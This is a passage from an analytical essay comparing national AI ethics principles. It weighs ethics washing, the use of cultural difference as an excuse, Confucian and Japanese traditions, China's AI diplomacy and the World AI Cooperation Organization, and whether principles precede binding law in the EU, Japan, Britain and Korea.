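- **Taiwan and mainland China.** They share much of their cultural heritage but have very different governments. Similar controls on what chatbots may say would favour culture, and different ones would favour institutions.
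- **A Korean frontier model.** If Korea succeeds in building one and then relaxes its rules for the largest models, its position as host or buyer was probably important, because its culture will hardly have changed in the meantime.

Researchers could test these explanations further by writing down, before the next sudden advance in AI capabilities, which governments they expect to act and how. If institutions explain the differences, they should expect another executive order in Washington and another expert group in Tokyo. To test the cultural explanation, they would need to predict a response that those institutions would not have produced anyway.

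## Is the cultural language rhetoric, or does it do other work?

A principles document may be useful to the government that published it even if it does little to help forecasters predict safety regulation. Critics who call such documents rhetoric usually mean one of three things: the officials who wrote about harmony or dignity were insincere, they were sincere but nothing changed, or the language has effects, but not on safety rules.

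These verdicts need different evidence. An accusation of insincerity is a claim about motives, so the best evidence would be internal papers, or an official who praises a value in public and works against it in private. If a principle is sincere but has no effect, there is often a record of people who tried and failed to make it binding, like the members of the European Parliament whose general principles for all AI ended up in a recital. Evidence of other effects would come from treaties, surveys, technical standards or the way ministries work. Insincere language can also be effective, for example if a government wins foreign partners by professing a value it does not hold.

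### Ethics washing by companies and by states

Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments to gain trust or to put off binding rules. Wagner (2018) was one of the first to make this charge, in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and credited the term to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner argued that policymakers who felt they had to do something about technology, but couldn't or wouldn't regulate it, were choosing ethics as the "easy" option.

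Wagner's corporate example is Google DeepMind. At a conference, a member of its ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

Wagner's governmental example is the European Commission, which was then planning ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it didn't simply call for the Charter to be implemented. A guideline gives no one a right to go to court, so the plan would turn existing rights into "potential fundamental rights". Wagner expected the Commission to make these rights binding only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

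The evidence for that prediction is mixed. An EU law was promised before anyone could see whether companies were following the guidelines. But EU legislators banned "nudification" systems in 2026 only after such apps had spread, and Japan proposed penalties after companies had refused to cooperate. Wagner's account better explains how governments tighten rules than how they start making them.

For companies, the charge predicts that a firm will publish principles when regulation looks likely, lobby against the regulation and change little about its products. It is less clear what it predicts for a state, which does not need to escape a law that it could simply decline to pass. There are at least three versions:

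| What the government is doing | What this predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting its companies | Principles, then few binding duties on developers | Fits Britain on frontier models and Japan until 2026, but not China or the EU |
| Protecting itself | Strict duties on companies and exemptions for the state | Fits Chinese state access to personal data and the EU's exemption for military AI, but not US federal policy, which has bound agencies more than companies |
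| Deflecting foreign criticism | Stronger promises abroad than in domestic law | Partly fits China, which calls abroad for AI to stay under human control but does not cover this in its compulsory tests before launch |

A state that publishes principles and then regulates companies strictly is not using the principles to protect those companies. It could still be using them to protect itself, so China's strict rules are weaker evidence against ethics washing than they seem.

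Wagner also proposed six criteria for telling serious frameworks from superficial ones. They include early participation by the people affected, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. Korea's 2026 principles do fairly well on participation, because the ministry held a public forum, but badly on oversight, because nobody checks whether companies follow them.

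The opposite mistake is to dismiss everything with the word "ethics" in it. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that disgust at companies' behaviour has led critics to treat moral philosophy itself as a cover for misconduct. Bietti defends ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people evaluate competing policies. This is a good defence of philosophy, but it doesn't automatically extend to a ministry's list of values, especially one that doesn't rank them.

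Green (2021) instead describes a dispute less about whether to be ethical than about what "ethics" includes and who gets to define it. This description fits the national documents well. In China, the Communist Party decides what core socialist values mean, while in Europe, 52 experts argued over red lines and legislators later overruled their compromise.

### Cultural difference as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, makes a more specific accusation in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). A government or company that wants to disregard an ethical value can use local culture as an excuse in two ways. It can claim that the culture lacks the value, for example that people there do not care about privacy, or that the culture has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention.

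Wong still treats culture as relevant, arguing in the same article that human rights approaches to AI need an account of cultural values, partly because they may not apply straightforwardly outside the West without one.

The argument long predates AI. In 1996, during a debate over human rights in East Asia, Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* observed that governments seldom use culture to justify slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing. Culture plays a larger role for rights without universal agreement, where disputes are often about priorities.

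AI rules show a similar pattern. Chinese, European and American documents all treat weapons and cyberattacks as dangers, but the governments differ on what a chatbot may say about politics and what data the state may see. If governments use culture as an excuse, they probably do so in rules on speech and surveillance. So far, no government in this comparison seems to have used its culture to justify weak protection against frontier risks.

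*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) offers a different diagnosis. It argues that misunderstandings play a larger role in undermining trust between East and West, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. The paper appeared a few months before Wong's article in the same journal, so it is not a direct reply.

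One of its examples is China's social credit system, a collection of separate schemes, many of them aimed at problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. The scores come mostly from financial institutions. Western commentators often misdescribe the system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. The other example is privacy. Chinese authorities investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 in November for failing to meet data privacy standards. Chinese observers, in turn, tend to equate the West with the United States and overlook how much Europe differs from the US on privacy.

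These examples weaken one of the excuses Wong describes. A government that bans apps over privacy can't easily claim that its culture doesn't value privacy. It can still say that state access matters more, and mutual understanding wouldn't remove that disagreement. Western misunderstanding may help a government that wants an excuse, because foreigners who believe that Chinese people don't care about privacy are less likely to object.

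The paper does not measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding. It draws on a workshop of scholars who already worked across borders, and one co-author, Yi Zeng, led the drafting of the Beijing principles that the paper cites as evidence of common ground. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also accept that deep disagreements will remain, including over the relationship between the individual, society and the state.

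ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues propose looking for "overlapping consensus", the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on a norm among people who have different reasons for it. Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, can both support human rights although they disagree about the individual's place in the cosmos. Wong objected in 2009 that norms reached this way may be too "thin" to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several traditions each justify it.

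Wong's objection is strong against a principle like "respect privacy" but weak against a rule like California's, which gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. That deadline requires the same thing of developers whether people support it for Confucian, Kantian or commercial reasons. If governments can agree on duties like this, their statements of values could stay as different as they are now without making their safety rules diverge.

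### Scholars who think the traditions matter

Fung and Etienne explain Chinese principles through Confucian ideas about government rather than treating them as a cover for something else. In their account, Confucian thought favours rule "for the people" over rule by the people, and leaders earn authority through competence and moral example. The relevant virtues are *ren* (humaneness), *yi* (appropriateness), *li* (rite) and *zhi* (wisdom). Such a government can issue gentle principles because it assumes that citizens trust the state and that developers will discipline themselves.

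In support, they cite the political scientist Doh Chull Shin, who found that most people in East Asian countries with a Confucian tradition tend to favour "paternalistic meritocracy" and put economic well-being before freedom. If this is right, Western critics who call soft Chinese wording evasive may be misreading guidance that its audience takes seriously.

Figures in the same paper count against a strong version of the theory. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study that found 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Wealth may explain much of the gap, but a tradition of distrusting the state has evidently not kept democratic governments from using AI surveillance.

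For Japan, the argument usually starts from animism, the belief that objects can have spirits. Gal also traces it to Buddhism, in which inanimate things can "possess the character of the Buddha", according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*. The roboticist Naho Kitano connects such beliefs with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics. According to Connor Wright's summary of Kitano's work in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Japanese people see the spread of robots as so positive that they don't examine its ethics very deeply, and they assume that designers will make robots that keep to society's values.

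This would explain a preference for voluntary guidance rather well, but not why most Japanese people want AI regulated.

### Diplomacy

China's language about AI has its clearest effects abroad. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's overseas infrastructure scheme. Within days, China's UN ambassador, Zhang, wrote to ask the Secretary-General to circulate it to the General Assembly (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

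The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not use the word "harmony." It calls for a "people-centered approach" and makes "ensuring social security and respecting the rights and interests of humanity" a premise of AI development. The wording is nearly the same as in the expert committee's 2019 principles, so the domestic text probably influenced the diplomatic one.

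Most of the other distinctive points concern power between states. The text says that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and that no one should form "exclusive groups" to hold others back or use AI to interfere in their "social systems and social order". It accepts privacy and non-discrimination as values, so it does not use either of the cultural excuses that Wong describes. A government can already reject foreign criticism by appealing to sovereignty, without mentioning its culture.

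The initiative's cultural argument is indirect. It aims to help build "a community with a shared future for mankind". *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), which China's State Council Information Office published three weeks before the initiative, has a chapter on that idea's roots in history and cultural traditions.

In July 2025 China followed with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. The English version doesn't mention harmony either. The plan offers developing countries more concrete help, such as joint laboratories, training programmes, shared datasets and platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. It came a few days after the White House's AI plan, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

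A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At least seven more signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the agreement upholds a vision of "extensive consultation", a phrase also used in the 2023 initiative. This diplomatic slogan became part of a treaty in under three years, while harmony has had less success in entering Chinese domestic law.

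It is harder to show that the language attracted the members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states among the founders, so a shared Confucian heritage can't be the reason they joined. They might have been drawn by the appeal to sovereignty and equal access, or by the prospect of cheap technology. The diplomatic explanation would look wrong if membership followed existing Chinese loans and equipment sales and members never used the initiative's ideas in their own policies or UN votes.

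### Legitimacy at home

Governments may also use value language to persuade their own citizens that the government is the right body to control AI. In 2012, Hu Jintao told Chinese officials to use core socialist values to build public consensus, which is direct evidence of this intention. Du similarly reads Chinese AI ethics as a tool for reducing risks to public order and economic progress. An official can sincerely believe in social harmony and also know that talking about it helps the Party.

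The evidence that the cultural language works is much weaker. Fung and Etienne cite an Ipsos survey in which about 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, but Ipsos conducted it in September 2018, nine months before the national principles appeared. The principles therefore could not have created that trust, though they may have helped to maintain it.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether the cultural wording adds anything. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to two randomly assigned groups, justifying it to one in terms of harmony and to the other in terms of technical safety. If both groups approved of the rule and the government equally, the cultural wording would add nothing. In China, the researchers would also have to account for respondents who are afraid to criticise the government.

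### Guidance for standards bodies and courts

The drafting committee for China's 2025 testing standard turned "core socialist values" into a group of test questions. The phrase may have been only a heading, though, since other laws already prohibited most of the content those questions cover. If a later edition dropped the phrase but kept the same questions, that would show the drafters had not relied on it.

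The opposite test applies to "putting people first", a guiding idea in the same committee's voluntary framework. If this idea has any influence, future standards should include something that follows from it, such as a check that users can stop a system.

The claim that cultural language guides courts is still mostly a prediction. Judges could use the AI Act's recital on the ethics guidelines to interpret its rules for high-risk systems, but those rules do not apply yet. The claim would fail if judges eventually decided cases about those rules from the Act's articles alone, without using the recital.

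### Coordination among ministries

A shared vocabulary can help departments avoid giving companies conflicting advice. In 2024 Japan consolidated its earlier recommendations into a single reference for voluntary compliance and risk assessment, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). A company that had compared several documents could now start with one. The consolidation would not count as coordination if ministries kept publishing guidance with different definitions, or if companies still had to ask each ministry what the common text meant.

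In China, the term "harmony" has done little to coordinate the government as a whole, since the internet regulator prefers "core socialist values". It may still help the ten departments behind the ethics review measures coordinate with each other.

### A holding position until the law is ready

Drafting a law takes years, and a government can publish principles in the meantime to state its position. A government that is stalling can publish the same principles, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether a law is being prepared. Better evidence is whether officials had a date, a draft or a team working on a law when they published the principles.

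The EU is the best case of principles leading to regulation. Its officials had begun preparatory work on a law before the expert group finished the guidelines. In early 2020, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues observed that the group had strongly influenced the Commission's white paper. They expected principles of this kind to become a basis for binding regulation, and most of the guidelines' seven requirements did.

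Japan's 2019 principles do not fit as well, because serious discussion of legislation began only around 2024, when a working group proposed a draft Basic Act on the Advancement of Responsible AI. For nearly five years, voluntary guidance seems to have been the policy itself. Britain's 2023 principles began as a holding position, but the government never added the legal duty it had expected to add.

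Korea could provide a clear counterexample. One official's remarks about the draft suggested that the ministry might cite the 2026 principles as a reason to reject a bill. If it does, the principles will be replacing law, and Wagner's original charge will apply to them.
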